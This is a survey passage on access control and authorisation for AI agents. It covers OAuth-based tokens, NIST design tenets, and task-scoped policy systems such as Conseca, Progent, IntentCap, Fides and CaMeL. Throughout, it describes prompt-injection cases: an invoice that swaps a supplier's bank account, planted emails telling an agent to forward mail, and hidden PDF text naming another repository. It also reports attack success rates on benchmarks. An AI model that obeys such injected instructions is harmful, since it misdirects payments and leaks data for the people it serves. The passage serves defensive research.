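The Model Context Protocol originally had no authentication. Booth and colleagues report that its authorisation specification now follows the draft OAuth 2.1 standard. This lets a server require a token and check its scopes in a way that clients from different companies understand. According to Zhou and Zhang, the protocol and Agent2Agent, its counterpart for communication between agents, have standardised only authentication and coarse scopes. Limits such as "this supplier, this amount, once" still depend on extensions or on the service's own rules.

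The protocol also leaves a gap in how its servers authenticate to other services. If the company's payment tool runs on such a server, the assistant authenticates to the server, which must then authenticate to the bank. When South wrote in October 2025, the protocol had not fully standardised this second step, and developers often built their own solutions. If the server uses one general bank credential for all its users, the distinction between employee and agent is lost before the request reaches the bank.

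NIST has begun a project on these problems. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues proposed building and documenting working examples from commercial products, using standards that organisations mostly know already. OAuth would handle authorisation, SPIFFE would identify the software, and the System for Cross-domain Identity Management would create, update and remove agents' identities as it does employees' accounts. The paper is mostly a request for comments, and some of its questions are basic, such as how to define least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. The project covers only agents inside an enterprise. It excludes external agents from untrusted sources, and a bank would regard the accounts assistant as one of these.

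The paper drew about 650 emailed replies, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, and NIST has since decided to look at consumer uses too. Respondents disagreed about whether agents need new standards or only extensions of existing ones, and more favoured extensions. The OpenID Foundation (2026), replying to a separate NIST request for information, described a gap between the fine-grained control people expect from identity systems and what organisations have put in place. This gap would remain even if the standards were finished.

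*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October 2026, sets out ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, every agent should have an accountable identity, separate from the people and systems it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the stakes are higher. An agent's permissions should be kept separate from its decisions about what to try, and its actions should be recorded where it cannot alter them. NIST's recent documents call such agents "super intelligence" agents because an executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to use that term for AI.

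The tenets are design goals, and NIST accepts that current standards and products do not fully meet all of them. It also expects organisations to combine them. Stopping a confused deputy, for example, would require delegation, least privilege, policies that sit outside the agent, and access decisions that follow fixed rules. In the invoice case, delegation alone would let the bank identify the deputy but would not prevent the deputy from being tricked into misusing its authority.

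### What the bank can check from outside

The company can inspect its own assistant's instructions and logs, but the bank has to decide from what arrives with the request. The bank can identify which registered agent is calling by verifying the token's signature and the key that the sender holds. It can also verify the grant. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports three ways of doing this from a November 2026 talk by Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank. A service can keep the record of authority itself, ask an authoritative source such as an official register, or accept a signed credential that the agent brings.

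Finland already runs a service that lets online services check in real time whether someone may act for another person or an organisation. A signed credential works even without a connection, but an offline service cannot learn that the credential was recently revoked.

Eichholtzer also rated how well existing public infrastructure lets a government service check an agent. Support is strong for authenticating the person who approves an action and partial for establishing on whose behalf the agent acts. It is weak for proving that someone may represent a company, which often depends on administrative records alone. Support for confirming that a specific action falls within the agent's authority is still "to be built". The accounts assistant needs all four checks, since the bank may be certain that the employee approved the payment but unsure whether she may commit the company to it.

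Lastly, the bank can compare the amount and payee in the request with the grant, if the grant is detailed enough. It cannot verify why the assistant is making the request. *AI Agentic workflows and Enterprise APIs* (Tupe and Thube, 2025) proposes that agents state their intent in a header on each request, with a value such as "OrderStatusCheck". A bank would then have good reason to stop a payment request labelled as a balance enquiry. But the agent writes the label, and a signature on the header would prove who sent it, not that it was true. An assistant that had accepted the false bank details would honestly label its request as a supplier payment.

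The same applies to any explanation the agent gives. If the bank asked for the model's reasoning, it would receive text produced by the model or its host, and it could not independently confirm which documents influenced the decision. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga advises organisations to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim and to rely on the receiving system's own logs. He sells security services, but the advice is sound for a bank, because its log records what the assistant requested, however the assistant explains it.

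Better identification would therefore have changed what the bank knew, but it might not have saved the £1,840. The detailed token described above contains the supplier's account, which somebody has to supply before the employee sees the consent page. If the assistant takes it from the invoice file, the page shows the fraudster's account next to the supplier's name. An employee who doesn't check the account against the register will approve it. The bank then issues a token for one payment of £1,840 to that account, usable only by the company's assistant and for ten minutes. The assistant presents the token with the right key and stays within every limit. The money goes to the fraudster, and the bank has an accurate record of which agent sent it and on whose behalf.

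## Can permissions be fitted to a task before the agent acts?

The bank's detailed token allowed only one payment of £1,840, but the assistant had copied the account number from the invoice. A narrow permission therefore helps only if its details are right, which depends on who fills them in and what they read beforehand. Task-based access control, which R. K. Thomas and R. S. Sandhu described in 1997, gives a client the permissions for one task and withdraws them when the task ends. Several recent systems apply this idea to agents, usually with a language model writing the permissions.

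### A policy for one invoice

Fleming, Kundu and Kompella (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model*, give a formal definition. For a task $t$, let $\tau_{\text{tools}}(t)$ be the set of tools that the task needs. For each of those tools $s$, let $\tau_{\text{trans}}(t,s)$ be the operations the task needs from it, such as read or write. The policy for the task is then the set of pairs

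$$P_t = \{(s, x) \mid s \in \tau_{\text{tools}}(t),\; x \in \tau_{\text{trans}}(t,s)\}$$

The agent holds these permissions for the whole task. One service looks up the policy, a second puts it into a short-lived signed token, and a gateway in front of each tool checks the token.

For the invoice, $P_t$ would include reading mail, reading the supplier register and making payments, but not sending mail. That is still too broad, because "make payments" covers any account and any amount. A useful policy also needs conditions on the arguments of each call:

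| Tool | What the policy allows |
|---|---|
| Read mail | Messages from this supplier |
| Read supplier register | This supplier's entry |
| Make payment | One payment of at most £1,840, to the account in the supplier's register entry |
| Send mail | Nothing |

A checker applying this policy would block a payment to the fraudster's account, as would a payment tool that checks the register. The checker can enforce most of the conditions using only the request and the register, but to enforce "one payment" it must also keep a record of what the assistant has already done.

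Now suppose the supplier left a £64 delivery charge off the invoice and emails a corrected one for £1,904. The employee would pay it, but when the assistant requests £1,904, the checker refuses that too. A limit of £2,000 would have allowed the correction, but it would also have let a dishonest supplier add £160 to the bill. A genuine correction and a fraudulent one arrive in the same mailbox and may have the same wording.

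### When nobody has written the policy

In the original form of task-based access control, an administrator keeps a table of known tasks and their permissions. People give agents tasks that no such table includes, so Fleming and colleagues at Cisco replace the table with a language model called a judge. The judge receives the agent's stated goal, a list of tools with a risk score for each, and some fixed principles, such as preferring read-only access. It returns a policy, a combined risk score and an estimate of its own uncertainty between 0 and 1. If either the risk score or the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the request goes to a person. Otherwise the system issues an access token.

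In their examples, the thresholds are 8.0 out of 10 for risk and 0.6 for uncertainty. One agent's task is to count the day's sales leads and post the total to a Slack channel. Its riskiest tool scores 3.0 and the judge's uncertainty is 0.10, so it goes ahead. Another agent's task is to isolate a compromised database, which involves changing a firewall. The firewall tool scores 9.5 and the uncertainty is 0.75, so a security analyst decides.

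These are illustrations, and Fleming and colleagues report no experiments. They suggest giving each policy the highest risk score of any tool in it, which is cautious but would not help much with the accounts assistant. The assistant needs the payment tool for almost every task, so the risk score alone would send either every invoice or none to a person. The uncertainty estimate would have to separate the routine invoices from the odd ones, and nobody has yet shown that a judge's stated uncertainty matches how often it is wrong. Fleming and colleagues warn that a malicious agent could word its goal to obtain a broader policy than it needs.

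### What the policy writer may read

Three other systems also have models write policies but limit what a deceived model can do. In all three, ordinary code compares each tool call with the policy, so an injected instruction cannot influence the comparison. The instruction could still influence the policy, and the systems differ mainly in how they prevent that.

In Conseca, a system from Google, a model writes the policy before the agent starts, without seeing any untrusted text (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025, *Contextual Agent Security*). The model sees the user's request, the tools' documentation and whatever context the developer has decided to trust. In the prototype, this context included email addresses, file names and the date, but not the contents of any email or file. For each operation, the model writes a constraint and a reason in plain language, which a user can approve beforehand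 or an expert can audit later.

In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer her urgent work emails. The resulting policy lets the agent send mail only from her account, to addresses at her company, with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting anything. When the agent proposes a forbidden call, the checker returns the reason so that the agent can try something else.

The policy then stays the same for the whole run. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest that users might override a refusal, but their prototype lacks this feature and would refuse the £1,904 payment because the policy writer never sees the correction. They acknowledge the general problem, using the example request "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email", where a policy writer that cannot read the email cannot predict which actions to allow.

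*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) handles such requests by revising the policy as the agent learns more. In its main example, a user asks an agent to do what Alice's weekly to-do email says. The first policy, which a model writes from the request and the list of tools, allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account, so a second policy also allows reading mail, looking up the user's Slack name and posting to Slack. Once the agent has the name, a third policy restricts posts to that name. One of the recent messages contains an injection that tells the agent to forward the whole inbox to an outsider.

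Progent handles each possible update in three steps. First, a model decides whether the latest tool call is likely to require a new policy, without seeing what the tool returned. If so, the model reads the result and proposes a policy $P'$ to replace the current policy $P$. Finally, an SMT solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can hold together, compares the two. If $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that $P$ allows, the solver checks whether

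$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

If a new policy allows nothing that the old one forbade, Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise, the update needs approval. Even if the injection completely deceives the model, sending the inbox still requires approval. The deployer can assign approval to a person, a rule for each tool, or software that accepts or refuses every expansion. An organisation can also write fixed rules that apply to all tasks and that the model's policies cannot override.

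If a person has to approve the change, the corrected invoice would produce a request to raise the limit to £1,904, and a fraudulent correction would produce the same request. The solver can establish that the change would expand the assistant's permissions, but the employee has to work out whether the increase is justified.

Progent's rules also cannot count calls. Each rule checks only the tool's name and the arguments of the current call, so limiting the agent to one payment would require an update that removes the payment permission after the first payment. The solver would accept this update without approval because it only narrows the policy, but the model would have to propose it.

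IntentCap controls which source may supply each detail of a permission. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) distinguishes four sources. The user supplies the goal, the chosen files or other objects, the permitted destinations and any approvals. Workflow instructions supply the procedure, and a tool's schema supplies the form of the call. The runtime environment, which includes everything that tools return, can supply only observed values.

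A model combines these into a proposed lease, which is a short-lived permission for one operation with particular arguments, a budget and an expiry. Zheng and colleagues assume that an attacker may control this model completely, so a proposal has no effect until a checker accepts it. The checker confirms that each field came from the right source and that the lease stays within the user's authority. In their example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the result as one issue in a named code repository. The body of the issue may include text from the PDFs. If hidden text in a PDF names a different repository, the checker rejects the proposal because that name isn't in the user's request.

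IntentCap would have kept the fraudster's account number out of the permission, because an invoice cannot supply a destination. But a lookup in the supplier register is also a tool result, so the employee would have to choose the supplier's entry herself or authorise the register in advance as the place to find the account. To pay £1,904, she would have to enter the new amount, because a lease can never exceed what she has authorised.

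### How the three systems were tested

Shi, He and colleagues ran the most extensive tests, using an agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. One benchmark, AgentDojo, simulates banking, travel, Slack and office tasks and places injected instructions in the tools' results. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded there from 39.9% without a defence to 1.0%, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. On both, the agent completed about as many of the users' tasks with Progent as without it. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

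In these runs, Progent approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the 1.0% attack success rate reflects how well the policy-writing model resisted the benchmark's injections. The first policy, which the model wrote before reading any outside text, had already reduced the rate to 2.5% on its own. Refusing all expansions led to fewer successful attacks than approving them all. Having a person review the first policy and every expansion reduced successful attacks to zero.

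Only 6% of the policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so the reviewer would have had little to do. That figure may not hold elsewhere, because the experimenters allowed harmless read-only tools throughout and AgentDojo's tasks often have clearly defined goals. A finance office that keeps receiving corrected invoices might see many more requests for expansion.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent may loosen its policy after reading a malicious tool result. The solver now keeps this from happening silently, but it can still happen if the deployer chooses automatic approval or the user approves without reading. Progent also does not protect against an attacker whose goal the policy already allows, such as making the agent prefer one seller's product among several valid options. It does not check the text the agent writes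 to its user either.

In a smaller test of Conseca, Tsai and Bagdasarian gave an agent 20 file and email tasks on a simulated office computer and ran the set five times. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed 12.2 under a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none under one that forbade all changes, because every task involved writing something. Some of the failures under Conseca occurred because the policy blocked harmless steps. For instance, the agent would try to create an empty summary file before writing to it, the policy would block this because the task didn't strictly need it, and the agent would get stuck.

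To test security, Tsai and Bagdasarian planted an email with a request to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee's address. The agent without a policy forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort her mail. With Conseca, it could forward them only when the user had asked it to perform the tasks in urgent emails. This is a good demonstration of a policy fitted to the task, but one planted email is not enough to estimate how often attacks would succeed.

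Zheng and colleagues tested IntentCap on recorded events instead of live agents. The checker accepted nothing unsafe in 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, and it covered all 3,813 legitimate actions in a separate set. When they treated the four sources as one, the checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused. Its accuracy therefore depends heavily on distinguishing between sources and on the component that assigns the labels. They have not yet tested attacks on that component or measured how often attacks succeed against a complete agent.

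### Predicting the permissions from the task

All these systems depend on a model's ability to work out which permissions a task needs. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured this ability with 600 invented tasks from six departments of a fictional company. Each task had a label listing which of 15 permissions it needed, such as reading a database or sending external email. Noyan trained a small language model, RoBERTa-large, on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100.

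Noyan gave each permission a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk, so an agent with all 15 had a total exposure of 31. Limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9% of that exposure, and adding the model's predictions brought the total reduction to 84.4%. Few companies would give an agent every permission, so the department limit is a more realistic baseline. The model's predictions removed 78.3% of the exposure that remained under that limit.

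These figures count every permission removed, including ones the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. RoBERTa-large withheld a necessary permission from 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model from Anthropic that saw only six examples, did so for 11%. However, it granted at least one unnecessary permission in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for RoBERTa-large. Before the experiment, Noyan had decided that a practical system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they needed and grant permissions with an average precision of at least 0.90. No setting of either model met both conditions.

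Noyan attributes much of the remaining error to the list of permissions. The "read database" permission, which covers both harmless and highly sensitive records, accounted for a quarter of the unnecessary grants. Splitting it by sensitivity might help more than a better model would. The study used only legitimate tasks. Noyan expects the model to grant too much if an attacker can alter the task description, but nobody has measured by how much.

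A third layer of rules removed dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and making web requests. These rules made no difference when the model was working, because its predictions never contained a forbidden pair. When Noyan bypassed the model and applied the rules to whole departments, they blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks in three departments. Nearly all of those tasks needed only one permission from the pair, but the department held both. Noyan recommends checking combinations as the agent uses them, instead of removing permissions at the start.

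### A deceived agent and a completed payment

Narrow permissions don't make a model harder to deceive. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) therefore counts compromise and harmful execution separately. The agent is compromised if the model makes a request that the task doesn't authorise, and harmful execution occurs if the service also carries out that request. For example, an assistant that asks a bank to pay a fraudster is compromised even if the bank refuses.

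Hagverdiyev took one request from a model that had read an injected instruction, reset the tools, and submitted the identical request under four conditions. The first used a broad token, the second limited the token to particular actions and resources, the third added proof that the sender held the right key, and the fourth used a separate program to check the policy. Reusing one request avoids a problem with how researchers usually compare policies, which is to run the agent again under each one. Because a model's output varies, the agent might request a deletion under one policy and a harmless read under another, and the second policy would look better by luck.

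The experiment used five small models in 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. In about 6,400 decisions, the models made 2,054 requests outside the task's authority. The service carried out 1,649 of them under the broad token and none under the other three conditions. The remaining 405 failed even with the broad token, so their failure can't be attributed to the narrower tokens. The service never refused a request that the task allowed.

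The zeros are unsurprising because Hagverdiyev supplied the correct permissions for each task, and a working checker will refuse anything outside them. The study shows that such a check can contain a deceived model if someone has written the right policy. Under the broad token, 8.9% to 37.8% of decisions led to harm, depending on the model. All the models were far weaker than today's leading ones, so these rates are limited evidence about current agents.

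After a refusal, each model had one chance to continue. It made an acceptable next move in 54% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, but Hagverdiyev didn't check whether it finished the task. A smaller test used six tasks from AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with broad permissions and in none of 24 with narrow ones. However, the agent completed the user's task in only five of the runs with broad permissions and six of those with narrow ones. In an earlier trial, an agent made the same legitimate payment twice, and the fixed permissions allowed both payments because each request was within scope.

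### Least privilege starts with the plan

Noyan's dataset has one correct set of permissions for each task, but in practice the right set depends on how the agent does the task. If the invoice has no purchase order number, the assistant could ask the employee for it or search all of the finance office's mail, and only the search requires access to the whole mailbox.

Zhou and Zhang require a plan's permissions to lie within the existing grant, written $A(\pi) \subseteq G$. The policy for this invoice covers only the supplier's messages, so the search fails this condition, while asking the employee meets it. If several plans meet the condition, Zhou and Zhang would compare how much each one reads and discloses, what it costs, and how much effort it demands from the user. When plans have no clear order, they suggest showing the alternatives and their trade-offs. For example, one plan might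 open sensitive files on the company's own machines, while another sends less sensitive data to an outside service.

Since the grant also has to allow exploration, Zhou and Zhang propose authorising a limited amount first and requiring a separate request for anything further. The assistant might begin with access to only the senders and subject lines of old messages. If a message looked likely to contain the purchase order number, the assistant could ask to open it.

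The choice of plan also affects how researchers should test these systems. If an experimenter fixes the plan in advance and checks whether the permissions fit it, the test cannot reveal that a less intrusive plan was available.

### From the approved policy to the service

A good policy can still lose its limits on the way to the service, as when a system turns "mail this summary to Alice" into a token with the scope "send mail". Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as a second condition. Let $P$ be the policy that the user approved and $[\![P]\!]$ the set of effects it allows. Let $M(P)$ be the tokens and rules that implement the policy, and $\mathcal{E}(M(P))$ the effects that those controls permit in practice. A mapping $\alpha$ describes these effects in the policy's own terms. The controls preserve the policy if

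$$\alpha(\mathcal{E}(M(P))) \subseteq [\![P]\!]$$

In the mail example, $[\![P]\!]$ contains only the delivery of this summary to Alice. The token permits any message to any address, so $\mathcal{E}(M(P))$ includes an email to Bob. The mapping $\alpha$ maps that email to a message with Bob as the recipient, which is outside $[\![P]\!]$, so the condition fails. The condition fails even if the agent never writes to Bob, because it depends on what the controls allow. A hundred test runs in which the agent wrote only to Alice would not show that the token was narrow enough.

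Controls can also be stricter than the policy. A mail service that refused all attachments would satisfy the condition, but Alice might not get her summary.

Progent's solver similarly compares two sets, but both describe tool calls in Progent's own language. It would therefore not detect a change in a tool's behaviour if the tool's name and arguments stayed the same.

According to Zhou and Zhang, software could check their condition automatically under three assumptions: the policy and tool descriptions use a suitably restricted logical language, $\alpha$ includes every effect a call might have, and the tools have no unmonitored route to the outside. The first depends largely on design. The other two require detailed knowledge of each tool, which a company may not have if another firm runs the tool.

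### Cloudflare's case for smaller agents

*The Agent Access Model*, an article by Silverlock on Cloudflare's blog, proposes to "make the agent's capability smaller, so there is less to judge". Many other proposals try to make each access decision more intelligent. Silverlock contrasts his approach with Google's Beyond Zero, which he describes as putting a reasoning engine behind each decision, though he thinks the two can work together. The article recommends running the controls on "a programmable network and compute platform", and Cloudflare sells services that can host them. It describes a reference design and reports no measurements.

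In Silverlock's model, someone writes a template for each kind of task, such as a reconciliation that may read three named tables and post to one channel. When a run starts, the system keeps only the permissions that the template allows and that both the person who started the task and the agent's service hold. It then applies any further limits set by the owners of the data. Nobody can expand the resulting permissions during the run, even with a person's approval.

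Certain events further reduce the permissions an agent can have. In Silverlock's example, an agent compares a payment processor's nightly report with two ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team. At first it may also contact the processor's support desk. The report contains protected data, so the system withdraws access to the processor and the support desk before it lets the model read the report. One ledger entry contains an injected instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to do so, but the system refuses. The agent cannot leak the history through the summary either, because the summary's fixed format allows only statuses and totals.

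Silverlock prefers this to asking people for more approvals, because people who see a stream of harmless requests stop reading them. He cites Windows User Account Control, whose confirmation prompts users learned to click through. The objection applies to Progent too, since its guarantee lasts only until someone approves an expansion. Under Silverlock's model, the accounts assistant could not ask for a higher limit after finding the corrected invoice. The run would end without a payment, and the employee would have to start a new task for £1,904. This takes longer, but she would be setting the amount herself instead of responding to a request that a fraudster's email might have prompted.

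One objection to narrow grants is that they make agents less useful. Silverlock concedes that broad restrictions will block harmless work, especially while an organisation's labels for sensitive data are crude. He proposes using the record of refusals and unused permissions to improve the templates. A policy owner reviews each proposed change, and approved changes apply only to later tasks. He warns against widening a template merely because the same refusal keeps occurring, since an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine.

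The experiments suggest that setting permissions in advance can keep an agent from completing many of its tasks. Noyan's small model left about a fifth of tasks without something they needed, and Tsai and Bagdasarian's agent completed no tasks under the strictest fixed policy. A template should work much better for the nightly reconciliation, which needs the same report and ledgers every time and is close to the work of an ordinary client. A template would be harder to write for an assistant that does whatever its user's manager asks for by email. Silverlock himself advises companies to start with a single agent that has a well-defined job, and to use its activity log to work out which permissions it needs.

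## Can harmful sequences be blocked without judging the agent's purpose?

Suppose the company gives the accounts assistant a fifth tool, which reads the ledger of all the company's payments and balances. The assistant needs the ledger to answer questions about old invoices, and it needs to email suppliers outside the company. But a policy that allows both also lets the assistant read the ledger and then mail it to a stranger. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, describes this composition problem, in which permitted actions together cause a leak. Most policy engines decide each request independently and keep no memory of the session, so they can't refuse an outside message on the grounds that the agent read something confidential earlier.

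Removing one of the two permissions before the run would block legitimate tasks, as in Noyan's experiment, so a checker has to look for the combination during the run. This requires a record of the agent's actions but no judgment of its purpose.

### A rule with a memory

In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out which rules such a check can enforce. He considered monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break a rule. They can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violation shows at a definite point in a run. If $P$ is the set of runs that a rule allows, the rule is a safety property when every forbidden run $\sigma$ has a finite opening part $\sigma_{\le i}$ that no continuation $\tau$ can repair:

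$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \tau:\; \sigma_{\le i}\,\tau \notin P$$

A monitor can check only what the agent has done so far, so halting a run is unjustified if later actions could still make it acceptable. "Send no outside mail after reading the ledger" is a safety property because the assistant breaks it at the moment of sending. An assistant that has delayed for a month could still satisfy "Pay every approved invoice eventually" by paying tomorrow, so that rule is not a safety property.

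The ledger rule needs only two states:

| State | Read the ledger | Mail a colleague | Mail an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger not read | Allow, and move to "ledger read" | Allow | Allow |
| Ledger read | Allow | Allow | Refuse |

Keeping this kind of session record takes very little computing time. The core of Tallam's design, which keeps one, decides each request in under ten microseconds, but Tallam has not yet tested the full system with a live agent.

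Other rules of this kind track more than one fact. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) describes one that Meta calls the "Agents Rule of Two". An agent can usually do serious harm only if, in one session, it reads material from sources nobody has vetted, can reach confidential data or use special privileges, and can also send something outside or alter a system. A monitor could track all three and ask a person before the agent combines them. The accounts assistant would trigger this check on nearly every invoice, since its job is to read suppliers' mail, consult company records and make payments.

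The two-state rule is also crude. If the assistant checks the ledger and then tries to ask a supplier for a missing order number, the monitor blocks the message even though it contains nothing from the ledger. The rule also fails to catch a leak if the assistant saves ledger entries to a file in one run and mails the file in the next. Both faults arise because the rule tracks the agent's actions rather than the data.

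### Labels that travel with data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and restricts where labelled data may go. Fides, a system from Microsoft, applies it to agents. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each value two labels. One records whether it is trusted ($T$) or untrusted ($U$), and the other lists the people who may read it. Anything computed from two values is untrusted if either of them was, and only people who could read both may read the result. For a trusted value with readers $R_1$ and an untrusted one with readers $R_2$, the combined label is

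$$(T, R_1) \sqcup (U, R_2) = (U,\; R_1 \cap R_2)$$

If the employee and her manager may read the ledger, and the employee and a supplier may read an email, then only the employee may read a summary of both.

Fides compares these labels with a policy before each tool call. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The first allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to act and all the arguments are trusted. The second allows a message to be sent only if every recipient is a permitted reader of its contents. This second policy stops the assistant from mailing ledger entries to a supplier but lets it ask for an order number. It could also block the email that tells one supplier what a competitor charges, because the recipient isn't a permitted reader of the competitor's prices. The checker doesn't have to read the message or work out why the assistant wrote it.

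A language model's output is difficult to label precisely because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced it. The safe choice is to give the output the combined label of everything in the context. But then, once the assistant had read one supplier's email, all of the assistant's later requests would be labeled untrusted, so it could make no more payments in that run.

### Hiding outside text from the planner

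Both Fides and an earlier system, Google DeepMind's CaMeL, deal with this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans. They build on a two-model pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts facts from emails and other outside text. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

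An injection that succeeds against the quarantined model can change a variable's value in this program, but it can't add a step. The policy function is meant to catch the changed value.

Fides keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which a planning model plans as it goes. When a tool returns untrusted data, Fides stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. It can also read the variable's contents, but then its context becomes untrusted and it may lose access to tools it needs later.

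Some tasks require the planner to learn something from the data. When a user asks the assistant to create a calendar entry only if an email requests a meeting, the planner has to know whether one does. Costa and colleagues suggest restricting the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer, which cannot contain an injected instruction. A policy may then accept that answer even if it would refuse free text.

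### From the invoice file to the blocked payment

Under Fides with the stricter payment policy, the fraudster's line in the invoice would travel as follows.

| Step | What happens | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The employee asks the assistant to pay the supplier's invoice for £1,840 | The request is trusted |
| 2 | The assistant opens the invoice, and Fides stores the text in a variable | The text is untrusted |
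| 3 | The quarantined model finds the new account number in the text | The number is untrusted |
| 4 | The planner requests a payment of £1,840 to that number | The decision and amount are trusted, the account is not |
| 5 | The checker finds an untrusted argument and refuses | |

The checker refuses the payment without determining whether the account is fraudulent, so it would also refuse a genuine change of bank. The assistant can make the payment only if it takes the account from the supplier register and the company has labelled the register as trusted.

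Even then, it matters how the assistant looks up the entry. In Fides, a tool's result inherits the labels of the arguments that the agent supplied. The account therefore comes back trusted if the employee named the supplier, but untrusted if the assistant copied the name from the invoice, even though the register itself is sound. This precaution is sensible because a fraudulent invoice could name another supplier that the fraudster controls. The payment reference is a smaller problem. The assistant would often copy it from the invoice, so the company could write a policy that requires a trusted amount and account but accepts an untrusted reference.

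Costa and colleagues used a weaker payment rule in their experiments. It ignored the labels on the arguments and checked only whether the decision to call the payment tool was trusted, so it would have let step 4 through. The stricter policy blocks the payment by design, but their results don't show how an agent would perform under it.

### How many tasks the agents still finish

The experiments used the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Shi and colleagues tested Progent. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking them. All the agents used o1, an OpenAI model from 2024.

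| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| Ordinary agent, label checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| Fides, label checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

Adding label checks to an ordinary agent lowers average completion across the four columns from 84% to 44%, and hiding data in variables raises it to 61%. Many of the banking failures were intended, because those tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and the policy exists to prevent outside text from directing payments.

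In the security tests, which used GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on the ordinary agent and none on Fides with its checks on. However, they had labelled as untrusted any data field that one of the benchmark's attacks used. A deployer doesn't know which fields future attacks will use and will sometimes label a dangerous one as trusted.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, think such comparisons are unfair to the defences because the undefended agent acts without asking anyone, whereas many real products ask the user before each consequential action. They reran the benchmark with the model o3-mini and counted only the tasks that an agent finished without any human approval. An ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3%, Fides finished 50.1%, and their own design, Prudentia,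 finished 59.1%. On this measure the labels help the agent do more, because they identify actions that need no approval. This benefits a company that would otherwise insist on approvals, but not one that would let the agent act freely.

Prudentia gives the planner the labels and policies so it can avoid plans the checker would refuse. It also lets the agent ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which means marking it as trusted. If a harmless email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

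The figures for CaMeL are harder to interpret. Kolluri and colleagues report that CaMeL and Fides reduced task completion by up to 30% in published tests. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack. With Progent, the agent completed 59 of the same tasks, and 24 attacks succeeded. The experimenters were promoting a rival system and had to adapt CaMeL's code for their setup, so 29 is a weak estimate of how many tasks an agent can complete with CaMeL.

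A drawback of CaMeL's design is that its planner must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) notes that tool descriptions therefore have to specify each tool's output format, which AgentDojo's default descriptions don't. This is a small job that developers do once for each set of tools. Planning in advance is much harder when the agent operates a computer through its screen, because almost anything might appear next. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for such tasks averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 on AgentDojo.

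A fixed plan can also fail because of an ordinary fault, such as missing software. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) points out that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy. The benchmark probably makes fixed plans look more practical than they are. Its attacks also don't adapt to the defence.

### Rules about the whole run

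A plan written in advance has one advantage, which is that software can examine it before anything happens. The *CaMeLoT* system converts CaMeL's program into a model with a finite number of states and checks every path through it. One of its rules would apply directly to the invoice:

$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{send money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient tainted} \lor \text{amount tainted})\big)$$

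$\mathbf{AG}$ means "on every path, at every point", and "tainted" means derived from untrusted data. A plan that took the account number from the invoice would fail this check before the assistant opened any messages. The checker then returns the path that breaks the rule so the planning model can revise the plan.

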